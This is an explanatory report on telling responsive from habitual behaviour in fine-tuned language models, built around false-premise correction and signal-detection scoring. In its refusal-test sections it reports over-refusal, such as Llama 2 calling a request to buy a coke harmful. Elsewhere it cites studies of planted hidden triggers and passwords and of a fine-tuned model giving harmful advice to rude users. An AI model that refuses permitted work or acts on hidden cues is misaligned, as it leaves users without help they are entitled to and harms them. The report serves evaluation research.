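# Responsive and Habitual Behaviour in Fine-Tuned Language Models

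## What separates a responsive behaviour from a habitual one

People who build and use language models can shape their behaviour with written instructions or by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They might want the model to ask a clarifying question when a request is vague, joke with its users, or point out a mistaken assumption. The resulting behaviour is responsive if it appears only where the situation calls for it, and habitual if it appears everywhere, so that the model asks for clarification even when a request is perfectly clear. The two look identical in the cases most people would think to test.

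Suppose developers have taught a model to point out when a question rests on a false premise. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "How many eyes does the sun have?", which assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because it doesn't make that assumption. Annotators also rewrote each of the paper's false-premise questions, with as few changes as possible, into one whose premise is true. One pair asks first for a piece of software developed by Edison, and then for one developed by Bill Gates. A good reply to the first question explains that Edison did not make software, while a good reply to the second is "Windows".

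Suppose the trained model objects to 95 of 100 false-premise questions. It may have learned to tell false premises from true ones, but a cruder model that denies whatever a question takes for granted 95% of the time, true or false, would get the same score. Both models answer a question about Edison's software correctly, but if asked about Gates's software, the crude one will probably say that Gates never developed any. A test made up entirely of false-premise questions cannot distinguish the two models because it includes no true premises.

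Some real tests check only whether a model challenges false assumptions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces word for word the instructions for one automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives a question, the false assumption in it and the correct information. It returns 1 if the answer challenges the assumption and 0 if the answer goes along with it. This is a sensible way to test whether a model accepts errors, but it doesn't measure how the model handles a sound question. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) argue in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that evaluations in general concentrate on false-premise questions and often ignore ordinary ones, although most of the questions people ask are ordinary.

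### A behaviour and the condition that brings it out

Philosophers call what a thing would do under given circumstances its disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) pairs a manifestation (what the thing does) with a stimulus condition (what brings it out), in the general form "disposed to M when C". A glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck. Both parts matter when testing a model. "Objects to premises" gives only the manifestation, and adding "when the premise is false" supplies the condition.

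The encyclopedia entry distinguishes conventional names for dispositions, such as "fragile", which leave the stimulus unstated, from canonical names, which state it, as in "the disposition to break in response to being struck". Most of the words people use for a model's character, such as "playful", "humble" and "curious", are conventional. Anyone who wants to test for such a trait has to translate its name into the canonical form before writing any test questions, and the translation can be awkward. The entry raises the question of whether "fragile" covers twisting as well as striking, and offers no easy answer. The stimulus for playfulness is at least as hard to specify. It could be a joke from the user, low stakes, or an explicit request, and each choice leads to a different test. Correcting false premises is a convenient running example because the name of the behaviour already contains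 its condition.

On the simplest philosophical account, an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. The crude model would nearly always object if a premise were false, so on this account it is disposed to object to false premises, just as the discerning model is. The account places no requirement on what happens when C is absent. A test of language models therefore has to check both that the behaviour appears when the condition holds and that training has not made it common when the condition does not hold.

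Two standard puzzle cases from philosophy also apply fairly well to models. In the first, a fragile glass survives a blow because packing material protects it. Philosophers call the packing a masker. An instruction to answer in one word could likewise stop a model from correcting a false premise, and a tester who left the instruction in place would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't correct such premises. In the second, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but not because it is fragile, and the man is called a mimicker. Similarly, a model may object to a false medical premise only because it objects to medical questions in general. Philosophers still argue over what these cases prove, but one reply is to state the stimulus more exactly ("when struck without packing"), which is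 reasonable advice for testers too.

Some writers on language models use "disposition" for a tendency that doesn't depend on a condition. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) defines it as a stable behavioural tendency that shows across diverse tasks, with persistence and humility among the examples. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training, the part of training that shapes a model's personality, as crafting a stable base persona. Traits of this kind are meant to appear everywhere, so appearing everywhere is a fault only in a behaviour that was supposed to have a condition.

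### The two-by-two table and the outcomes

The trigger is the feature of a situation that makes the behaviour appropriate, such as the false premise in the running example. A test prompt that contains the trigger is a trigger case, and one without it is a control case. The behaviour can appear or fail to appear in either case, so there are four possible results.

| | The model objects to the premise | The model does not object |
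|---|---|---|
| **Trigger present:** software developed by Edison | Hit: the model points out that Edison made no software | Miss: the model invents a program and credits Edison with it |
| **Trigger absent:** software developed by Bill Gates | False alarm: the model denies that Gates developed software | Correct restraint: the model names Windows |

The hit rate is the share of trigger cases in which the behaviour appears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control cases in which it does. The 95% in the example is a hit rate, and it fills in only the upper row of the table. Selectivity is how well the behaviour separates trigger cases from control cases, and testers measure it in more than one way.

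Both rates should be compared with those of the starting model, which is the model before the prompt or training under test, because few models start at zero. Suppose the starting model objects to 60 in 100 false premises and, mistakenly, to 3 in 100 true ones (the figures here and below are invented). If training moves those rates to 95 and 4, the new behaviour is responsive, because it is frequent on trigger cases and still close to the starting model's rate on control cases. If they move to 95 and 90, it is habitual, because training has made it frequent on both. If they move to 61 and 3, the behaviour is unchanged. Many real results will fall in between. A model at 95 and 30 objects much more often to false premises than to true ones, but it also objects to nearly a third of the true ones, and a developer would want to know both facts.

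Comparing a trained model with its starting model shows what the training changed, but not how well the trained model behaves overall. If the starting model already contradicts 40 in 100 sound questions and training adds nothing to that rate, "responsive" fairly describes the effect of the training, but the trained model is still annoying to talk to. It is better to report the starting rates next to the new ones than to use one word for both the training's effect and the finished model's behaviour.

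A model can also score well by responding to the wrong cue, where a cue is any feature of the input that the behaviour depends on, intended or not. Suppose every false premise in the training data concerned medicine, while all the sound questions concerned history. The model could equally well learn to object to false premises or to medical questions. If the test questions are divided the same way, a model that objects to medicine can object to 95% of the false-premise questions and 4% of the sound ones, and these scores don't distinguish it from a responsive model. However, it also objects to sound medical questions, and it makes up an answer when asked about Edison's software, a false premise outside medicine. The sound medical question is a look-alike control, which shares its topic or wording with the trigger cases and lacks only the trigger.

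Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, study a related but more worrying outcome, in which a model behaves well on standard safety questions but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data. The bad behaviour is unwanted in every context, so this resemblance is a cue for it rather than a proper trigger.

The word "trigger" has another use that can confuse readers of the research literature. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), it means a feature that sets off a hidden behaviour, such as a rare marker that makes the model reply in French. This report calls that marker a cue, because nothing about it makes French the right language for the reply. Developers sometimes plant such cues on purpose, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) mentions passwords and fingerprinting keys (secret inputs that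 let an owner recognise a model) as examples.

"Responsive" and "habitual" are descriptive words here, as the field has no settled technical terms for this distinction. Dubiński and colleagues' "conditional" and "unconditional" misalignment are similar, but they divide behaviours differently, because a behaviour tied to the wrong cue is also conditional. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* discusses how far a learned behaviour extends beyond its training context. "Habit" has roughly its everyday sense, as in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), where the company calls its models' increasing use of goblins and other creatures in metaphors a strange habit.

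In research on animal learning, a habit is an action that a stimulus triggers and that persists after its outcome has lost its value. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal that keeps pressing a lever for food that experimenters have since poisoned. Such a habit can be tied closely to one particular stimulus, a possibility that *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) tested in rats. In this report, by contrast, a habitual behaviour appears whether or not its trigger is present.

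### Ways of giving a model the behaviour

When developers prompt a model, they change its input text but not its weights. The weights make up most of the model and are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects remain when the prompt is gone.

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Removing it restores the starting model. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) lists tone, wording, response length, topic boundaries and behaviours to avoid among the things it can govern. A system prompt for the running example might read: "If a question assumes something untrue, say so before answering." An advantage of written instructions is that they can state when a behaviour applies, as this one does, but developers do not always include such a condition. The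 system prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI has published in part, opens by describing the model as "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", without specifying when that description applies.

In few-shot prompting, the developer places in-context examples, which are sample inputs with sample replies, in the prompt so that the model can continue the pattern. The developer might show three questions like the one about Edison, each with a correction, and then the user's own question. The prompt no longer states when to correct, and these examples fit "correct false premises" and "always correct something" equally well. Adding an example in which a sound question gets a plain answer would rule out "always correct something".

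Exemplar training, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning or SFT, also uses examples of prompts and desired replies, but it changes the model's weights, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Training makes the example replies more probable, and this effect lasts into every later conversation without the examples in the prompt. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) points out that because the developer supplies only good replies, the method never explicitly contrasts a desired behaviour with an undesired one. A developer can include sound questions with plain answers, and the model will learn to imitate those too, but no example is labelled as a mistake.

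Preference training supplies that contrast. Each item consists of a prompt with a better and a worse reply, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate model to score replies. For the Edison question, the better reply would be the correction and the worse one an invented program. For the Gates question, the developer can reverse the roles by making the plain answer the better reply and the needless objection the worse one. The training data can therefore mark a false alarm as wrong, but only if someone has written such pairs.

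Reward training is reinforcement learning applied to a language model. The model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a simple program, another language model, or a reward model that developers have trained to predict which replies people prefer. DPO usually trains on replies collected beforehand, so the developer can read everything the model will learn from. In reward training, the model writes new replies, and the developer controls them only through the choice of prompts and the scoring rule. If the rule gives a point for every corrected premise and deducts nothing for a needless objection, the crude model from the start of the example would earn almost full marks on false-premise prompts.

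Developers often use several of these methods in sequence, starting with exemplar training, followed by preference or reward training, and adding a system prompt on top. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced. To measure the effect of preference training, a tester should therefore compare the preference-trained model with the exemplar-trained model under the same system prompt. A comparison with the original model would also include the effect of exemplar training.

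## Building the trigger cases and the control cases

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are reliable only if the prompts used to measure them are sound. If a supposed control case contains a false premise, the tester will count a good correction as a false alarm, and later statistical analysis will not reveal the error. Most of the work is therefore in preparing the prompts, before any model is tested.

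### Writing down the trigger

The tester first states the trigger as a condition that someone else could check by reading only the prompt. In the running example, the trigger could be "The question assumes a factual claim that a standard reference work shows to be false." Someone with an encyclopedia could sort most questions correctly by that rule. "The model ought to push back" would not work as a trigger because it describes the hoped-for reply.

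Some questions will still be borderline. A question about Sherlock Holmes's violin assumes things that are true only in the stories, and a question about a country's president may rest on a premise that was true until last month. The tester adds a line to the rule for each such case, for example that claims inside fiction don't count. The rule only needs to be clear enough that two people apply it the same way.

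Some triggers are much easier to check than others. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours with two kinds of planted cue. A syntactic cue is a surface pattern, such as a prompt that starts with "Hello!", and a short program can find it. Checking for a semantic cue, such as a request to fix spelling mistakes, requires a reader, and checking for a false premise requires a reader who also knows the subject.

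The person checking the cases has to see everything the model will see. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) studied clarifying questions with AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs each question with Wikipedia passages and counts it as unambiguous if it has one clear interpretation given those passages. "Who was the president?" is ambiguous on its own, but might not be after a passage about a particular year. Similarly, a false premise might no longer be false if the system prompt sets the conversation in a fantasy world.

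### Five kinds of prompt

Suppose a model's fine-tuning data consisted of short trivia questions about scientists and inventors, with answers that corrected any false premise. A test set for the model needs two kinds of trigger case and three kinds of control case.

| Kind of case | Example | What a responsive model does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger case like the training data** | Which novel did Isaac Newton publish in 1687? | Points out that his 1687 book, the *Principia*, was not a novel | The training did not work |
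| **Trigger case in new wording, topic and format** | I'm making a worksheet for my class. Please write two sentences on how penguins in the Arctic keep warm in winter. | Points out that no penguins live wild in the Arctic | The behaviour is confined to questions like the training data |
| **Minimal-pair control** | I'm making a worksheet for my class. Please write two sentences on how penguins in the Antarctic keep warm in winter. | Writes the two sentences | The model objects whether or not the premise is false |
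| **Look-alike control** | How do penguins that live near the equator keep cool? | Answers the question | The model objects to a topic, or to anything that sounds unlikely |
| **Ordinary unrelated prompt** | How should I thank a neighbour who watered my plants? | Suggests something | The behaviour has spread to requests of every sort |

The trigger cases that resemble the training data show whether the model learned anything. If the hit rate is low even there, a low false-alarm rate means little, since a model that never objects would have one too. These cases should be new questions of the same sort, because a model could answer the original ones from memory.

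A tester needs trigger cases in new wording to tell a general behaviour from one that works only on trivia about scientists. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals. The behaviour was strong on prompts from the training domain, but the model refused only 17.0% of 200 unsafe prompts from a general refusal test, compared with 59.0% for the base model. The paper suggests the model treated these requests as outside the scope of what it had learned. In other cases, a behaviour can generalise well beyond its training data. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In ordinary chat on subjects absent from the stories, including insulin doses and mortgage overpayments,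 the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

A minimal-pair control is a trigger case with only the trigger removed. Hu and colleagues' annotators made such controls by rewriting false-premise questions into true ones. In the example above, changing "Arctic" to "Antarctic" is enough. Because everything else stays the same, a difference between the two replies is hard to attribute to topic, format or difficulty. Such pairs are easiest to make when the cue is a fixed string. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses held-out prompts with and without a rare marker to check a model trained to reply in French after that marker. To make a control for an ambiguous question, the tester adds a detail. "Who played Annie?" has several answers because different actresses took the part in 1982, 1999 and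 2014, and naming the year leaves only one. AmbigQA contains rewrites of this kind. Su and Cardie's sample had 575 ambiguous questions with 2,460 such rewrites, and 425 questions that were unambiguous from the start. Abg-CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, also labels each question as ambiguous or not.

Sometimes the condition has two parts. A developer might want a correction only if the premise is false and the answer depends on it. One control should then have a true premise, and another should have a false premise that doesn't affect the answer, such as a request for a birthday message that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia. Shenoy and colleagues built some of their training data this way. They wanted models that answered one category of question wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. They therefore included questions from that category with the real password,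 questions from that category with a fake password or none, and questions from other categories with any password or none.

Look-alike controls don't have to be paired with particular trigger cases. The question about equatorial penguins works because its premise sounds false but is true (they live in the Galápagos). A question about why Newton slid a needle behind his own eyeball would work equally well, since he really did it. A model that has learned to object to anything surprising will pass the Antarctic control, whose premise is familiar, but fail these.

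A question that mentions a false claim without assuming it, such as "Do penguins live in the Arctic?", is also a look-alike, but an awkward one, because the right answer is "no" and a careless judge could mistake that for a correction.

Ordinary unrelated prompts can reveal a behaviour that has spread beyond factual questions, such as a model correcting its users while helping them write thank-you notes, but they can't replace the look-alikes. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against misuse led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

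### Decoys

A model may also have learned to react to anything odd in a prompt. Plain controls won't reveal this because they contain nothing odd. Shenoy and colleagues anticipated the problem in their training data. Each dataset for a cue-dependent behaviour contained 1,500 to 2,000 examples of the behaviour and 1,000 designed negatives, which pair a misleading prompt with a normal reply. Half of the negatives contained a cue not assigned to any model. The other half borrowed cues from ten other models' datasets, 50 from each.

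*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reused three of these datasets, each with its roughly 1,000 designed negatives. In one, the cue is a personal aside in brackets, such as "(My friend Li mentioned this yesterday.)", and the behaviour is to answer as if the conversation were a session at a computer terminal. If every other prompt were plain, a model could learn to do this after any stray addition. The negatives pair other stray additions with ordinary replies, so that broader rule fits the data poorly.

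These negatives are training examples, but a tester can write control cases the same way. For false premises, an unused cue might be a spelling mistake, as in "How do pengiuns in the Antarctic keep warm in winter?" A borrowed cue would be a feature that calls for some other behaviour, such as a request so vague that the model should ask what the user means. The model should not dispute a premise in either case.

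### Refusal tests as a model

Researchers have the most experience with look-alike controls in the study of refusals, where the behaviour is refusing and the trigger is a harmful request. By 2023 some chat models were refusing harmless requests because they sounded harmful. When a user asked one version of Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

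*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, some put violence in a video game, and others ask for private-sounding details about a fictional character. The researchers then made the smallest edit that turned each safe prompt into a clearly unsafe one, for example by changing killing a Python process (a running computer program) to killing a person. This gave 200 unsafe prompts, because some are paired with two safe ones. They made the trigger cases from the controls, the reverse of the order above, and each safe prompt is both a look-alike and half of a minimal pair. They also varied the vocabulary within each kind, since earlier work had suggested that very similar test cases make scores unstable.

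The results below count partial refusals as refusals.

| Model in *XSTest* | Refused, of 200 unsafe prompts | Refused, of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 100% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 100% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 36% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 96.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 8.4% |

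The two versions of Llama 2 are indistinguishable on the unsafe prompts, and GPT-4 looks very slightly worse than both, but the three differ widely on the safe prompts. The plain Mistral model would look best of all if judged only on the safe prompts, although it complied with most of the unsafe requests.

The totals also don't show which types of prompt cause the false alarms. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details and hardly any of most other types. Llama 2 with its system prompt did worst on violence in safe settings, fully refusing 24 of 25 prompts. A tester who writes several types of look-alike should therefore label each type and report its results separately.

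Researchers still use XSTest, and they usually report the refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts together. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) explains that a model can become less harmful simply by refusing more of everything. A model trained to give a fixed refusal rejected 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. The *PsychoSafe* model refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than the base model did, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones. Much of its low refusal rate on safe prompts may therefore come from refusing less overall rather than from good judgement.

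*SSP-Bench* (2026) gives another reason to report both. The models it tested that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A ranking based on harmful prompts therefore partly measures how readily models refuse anything. The study's measure of over-refusal had a weak negative correlation with XSTest, so we can't assume that one collection of look-alikes can stand in for another.

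Only harmless prompts can reveal that a model refuses every sensitive request, but the two halves of a test are easily confused when deciding which fault each can detect. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes the 600 toxic prompts of OR-Bench, a larger refusal test, as a control against such models, though it also says that good calibration requires low refusal rates on harmless prompts.

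Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that failing a type of prompt in their test reveals a specific weakness, but passing doesn't establish a general strength. This is true of any finite set of controls. They also acknowledge that all their prompts are short English questions without any earlier conversation.

### Two ways to spoil a control

The most common mistake is probably to write a control that still contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger case asks about penguins at the North Pole. A question about penguins at the South Pole would be an obvious but bad control, because its premise is also false. Antarctica's penguins breed on and around the coast, more than a thousand kilometres from the Pole. A model that pointed this out would be right, but the tester would record a false alarm.

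Published tests have this problem too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, asked 20 people to judge samples from several refusal tests. One sample came from OR-Bench's "hard" set of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts, chosen because at least three models refused them. The raters judged about half of that sample harmful, and nearly all the raters objected to a prompt asking how to express controversial opinions online without detection. A model that refuses many prompts in such a set may be right to refuse them. The selection method probably made the problem worse, because prompts that several models refuse are more likely to be harmful.

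The other mistake is a control that differs from its partner in more than the trigger. If the false-premise prompts are chatty requests from teachers and the controls are bare one-line questions, a model that objects to long prompts will look responsive. Deleting the trigger often causes this. In a test of whether a model is playful only when the user jokes, cutting the joke to make a control leaves a shorter and perhaps colder message. It is better to replace the joke with a plain remark of about the same length and warmth. *Story Imprinting* used similarly matched training stories, in which those without an insult were as long as those with one and drew on the same 140 scenarios.

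Its tests show how hard the matching can be. In the version described above, another model played the user and improvised. The researchers worried that some of the harmful advice came from the model backing down to placate a dissatisfied user, so they ran a second version with scripted user messages. In one scenario, the user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen and asks about something else. After the model replies, the conversation splits into two branches. The user thanks the model in one and insults its writing in the other, then in both asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, a drug related to naproxen.

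With the wording fixed, the model trained on 100 harmful stories almost never recommended the unsafe option, even after an insult. The model trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of the rude branches, depending on the scenario, and almost never in the polite ones. The looser test may therefore have picked up something besides the insult, but the four fixed scenarios differ from the original twelve in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The fixed openings also aren't fully matched, since the insulting one has 17 words, several of them in capitals, and the polite one has five. Adding a third branch with a long, shouted compliment would show whether length and capitals matter.

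### Checks before use

People who did not write the prompts should label each one for the presence of the trigger. They should see the prompts in shuffled order, without the writer's classification or any model's reply. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged each prompt together with a reply, and seeing a refusal could make a request seem worse than it is. Those raters also disagreed a good deal, and they split evenly over a request for help with a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display", which some read as a plan for fraud. When labellers split like this, the tester should sharpen the written definition or drop the prompt.

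A language model used in place of human labellers may have the same weakness that the test is meant to measure. When Su and Cardie asked models directly whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4 was right about roughly 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Most of the other models had the opposite bias and called unambiguous questions ambiguous. If GPT-4 had labelled the test set, it would have marked most of the ambiguous questions, which are the trigger cases, as controls.

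The test cases should also be kept separate from the training data. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because a reworded copy can also give away the answer. *PsychoSafe* excluded both overlapping prompts and altered versions of them. Minimal pairs need particular care. If the Arctic question is in the training data, the Antarctic question should not be in the test, since the model may have learned something about that one sentence. Developers of later models may also have trained on public tests without knowing it.

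Finally, the tester runs the whole set on the starting model to see which cases are at floor (the behaviour almost never appears) or at ceiling (it almost always does). Whether that matters depends on the change the tester expects. The models in Su and Cardie's study asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions, which leaves plenty of room to see training raise the rate but almost none to see it fall. If a starting model already corrects 98% of the false premises, training can hardly improve the hit rate, and the trigger cases need to be harder. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tested a prompting method, found two of its prompt sets saturated on all four of its models. As planned before the test, it reported those results as uninformative instead of counting them against the method.

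It is good if the starting model scores near zero on the control cases. But if every trained model also stays at zero, the controls may be too easy to expose errors. Three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused none of the safe XSTest prompts in their sample. The remedy is a harder set of look-alikes, though the error rate on prompts collected because models fail on them is not an everyday error rate. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 1,855 such prompts, and ten models wrongly refused 64% of them on average, far more than ordinary users would see.

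The same run supplies the starting rates, which can be high. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* attached a small add-on to fine-tuned models to make them describe their own behaviour. A model trained only on ordinary instructions described its tendency to give thorough answers on 55% of the prompts without the add-on and on 72% with it.

One run may not be enough to show that a prompt is too easy or too hard. Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to a prompt could flip a model from refusal to compliance, so trying a few rewordings is worthwhile before discarding a prompt. Any discarding should happen at this stage, based on the labels and the starting model's replies, because a tester who has read the trained model's replies will be tempted to remove the cases that went badly.

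## Scoring the results

Once the prompts are final, the tester runs each model on the whole set and records whether the behaviour appears in each reply. Suppose a developer uses two different methods to train models A and B to correct false premises, then tests both on 200 trigger cases and 200 control cases. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
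| Corrections on 200 trigger cases | 40 | 190 | 170 |
| Corrections on 200 control cases | 10 | 140 | 24 |
| **Hit rate (H)** | 20% | 95% | 85% |
| **False-alarm rate (F)** | 5% | 70% | 12% |
| **H minus F** | 15 points | 25 points | 73 points |
| **d-prime** | 0.80 | 1.12 | 2.21 |
| **Criterion (c)** | 1.24 | −1.08 | 0.07 |

Model A scores ten points higher than model B on the trigger cases. But A also objects to 140 of the 200 sound questions, while B objects to 24, so B is much better unless needless objections do almost no harm.

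The simplest measure of selectivity is H minus F. It is zero for a model that objects equally often to true and false premises, and 100 points for one that objects to every false premise and no true ones. But it also depends on how readily the model objects in general. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out that most performance measures, including the hit rate, H minus F and the percentage correct, are affected by both how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily the observer says yes. The last two rows of the table separate these two influences.

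### d-prime and the criterion

Both measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to questions such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone. The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that the signal is present. The amount varies from case to case, so the control cases form one bell curve and the trigger cases form another, further to the right. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. d-prime is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. The formulas are:

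d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The formulas follow from placing the peak of the control curve at 0, the peak of the trigger curve at d-prime and the threshold at t. The share of control cases above the threshold is F, so z(F) is −t. The share of trigger cases above it is H, so z(H) is d-prime − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d-prime. Adding them gives d-prime − 2t, which is −2 times the signed distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold.

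For model B, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.12) is −1.17, so d-prime is 2.21. In Excel, the formula is =NORMSINV(0.85)-NORMSINV(0.12). A positive c means the model tends to hold back, and a negative c means it tends to object.

A purely habitual change raises z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, so d-prime stays the same and c falls by that amount. A purely responsive change raises only z(H), so d-prime rises by the full amount and c falls by half of it. Because both kinds of change lower c, the tester has to check d-prime as well to tell them apart. Model A's c fell by 2.33 while its d-prime rose by only 0.32, which is close to the habitual pattern. Model B's c fell by 1.17 and its d-prime rose by 1.41, so its change was mostly responsive, with some spillover onto the controls.

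The example also shows why H minus F can mislead. A model with B's d-prime and A's criterion would have a hit rate of 98.6% and a false-alarm rate of 49.2%. Its H minus F would be about 49 points, well below B's 73, although it separates the two kinds of case equally well. D-prime can also mislead when reported alone. A model that corrected 10% of false premises and 0.1% of true ones would have a d-prime of 1.81, far above model A's, but would be nearly useless for catching errors. Any report should therefore include both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

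Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found two models that needed opposite corrections but that a single score can't distinguish. They used When2Call, which tests whether models call a software tool when they should. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

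The same researchers showed that training can move a model's criterion with little effect on its sensitivity. They wrote 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether to use a tool in some physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule computed how much the tool would help. They could then plot how often a model said yes against that score, with the slope of the curve standing in for d-prime and the point where it crossed one half standing in for c. To move the criterion, they added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations that made it readier to say yes, and trained an ordinary copy to imitate the altered one. To improve the model's judgement, they trained another copy on the correct answers. The results for Qwen3-8B on questions held out of training were:

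| Qwen3-8B | Slope (sensitivity) | Crossing point (criterion) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | +2.33 | 60% |
| Trained to imitate the altered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| Trained on the correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |

The change in slope in the second row was not statistically significant. The model became much more likely to say yes but did not clearly get better at telling when it should. Its accuracy still rose because it had started out too reluctant. Model A has a similar advantage over its starting model, getting 250 of 400 cases right compared with 230. The same kind of shift usually lowered accuracy in models that already acted too readily. The higher sensitivity in the third row did not carry over reliably to other tests, so even a large rise in d-prime may hold only for one kind of question.

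The two-curve picture is a simplification. d-prime is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that plain yes-or-no results can't test this. Dong and colleagues also found that models reacted to whether a tool would help but hardly at all to how much it would help, which fits a step better than a smooth curve. The value of c also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Harder look-alike controls will raise F and lower c even if the model hasn't changed, so two models' criteria are comparable only on the same prompts.

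### How certain the numbers are

With two hundred cases of each kind, the results are still fairly uncertain, so the table gives 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the rates use the Wilson method because the simplest textbook formula works badly near 0% and 100%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15% to 26% | 3% to 9% | 0.45 to 1.16 |
| Model A | 91% to 97% | 63% to 76% | 0.78 to 1.47 |
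| Model B | 79% to 89% | 8% to 17% | 1.90 to 2.52 |

The interval for model A's rise in d-prime runs from −0.18 to 0.81, so its training may not have improved its judgement at all. Model B's rise is clearly real, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.88.

For the controls, the important measure is the change from the starting model. B's false-alarm rate is 7 points higher than the starting model's, and if we treat the two sets of replies as unrelated, the interval for that rise is about 2 to 12 points. But both models answered the same prompts, so the tester can count only the prompts where their replies differed. If B objected to 16 sound questions that the starting model had answered plainly, and answered plainly 2 that the starting model had objected to, the interval narrows to about 3 to 11 points. Either way, B's training added some false alarms, which a tester who looked only at its excellent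 d-prime might have missed.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison stage by stage. They planted traits such as cheerfulness in a Llama model's training data and measured how often each trait appeared in replies to ordinary prompts in the stock model, after exemplar training and after preference training.

Extra replies to the same prompt add less information than extra prompts. Five replies to each of 200 controls are not 1,000 independent cases, because a prompt that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. A common remedy is the bootstrap. The tester repeatedly draws random sets of prompts from the test, with all their replies, and sees how much the result varies. Minimal pairs should stay together in each draw.

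Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because z is infinite there. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. Its advocates apply it to every result, extreme or not, which lowers each d-prime in the example by about 0.02. The main alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases.

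Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule in simulations with known true values. The log-linear correction was usually less biased. Its average estimate of d-prime was always too low, while the 1/(2N) rule's could be too high or too low. The bias was worst for observers who said yes to nearly everything, as a strongly habitual model does. With a true d-prime of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials.

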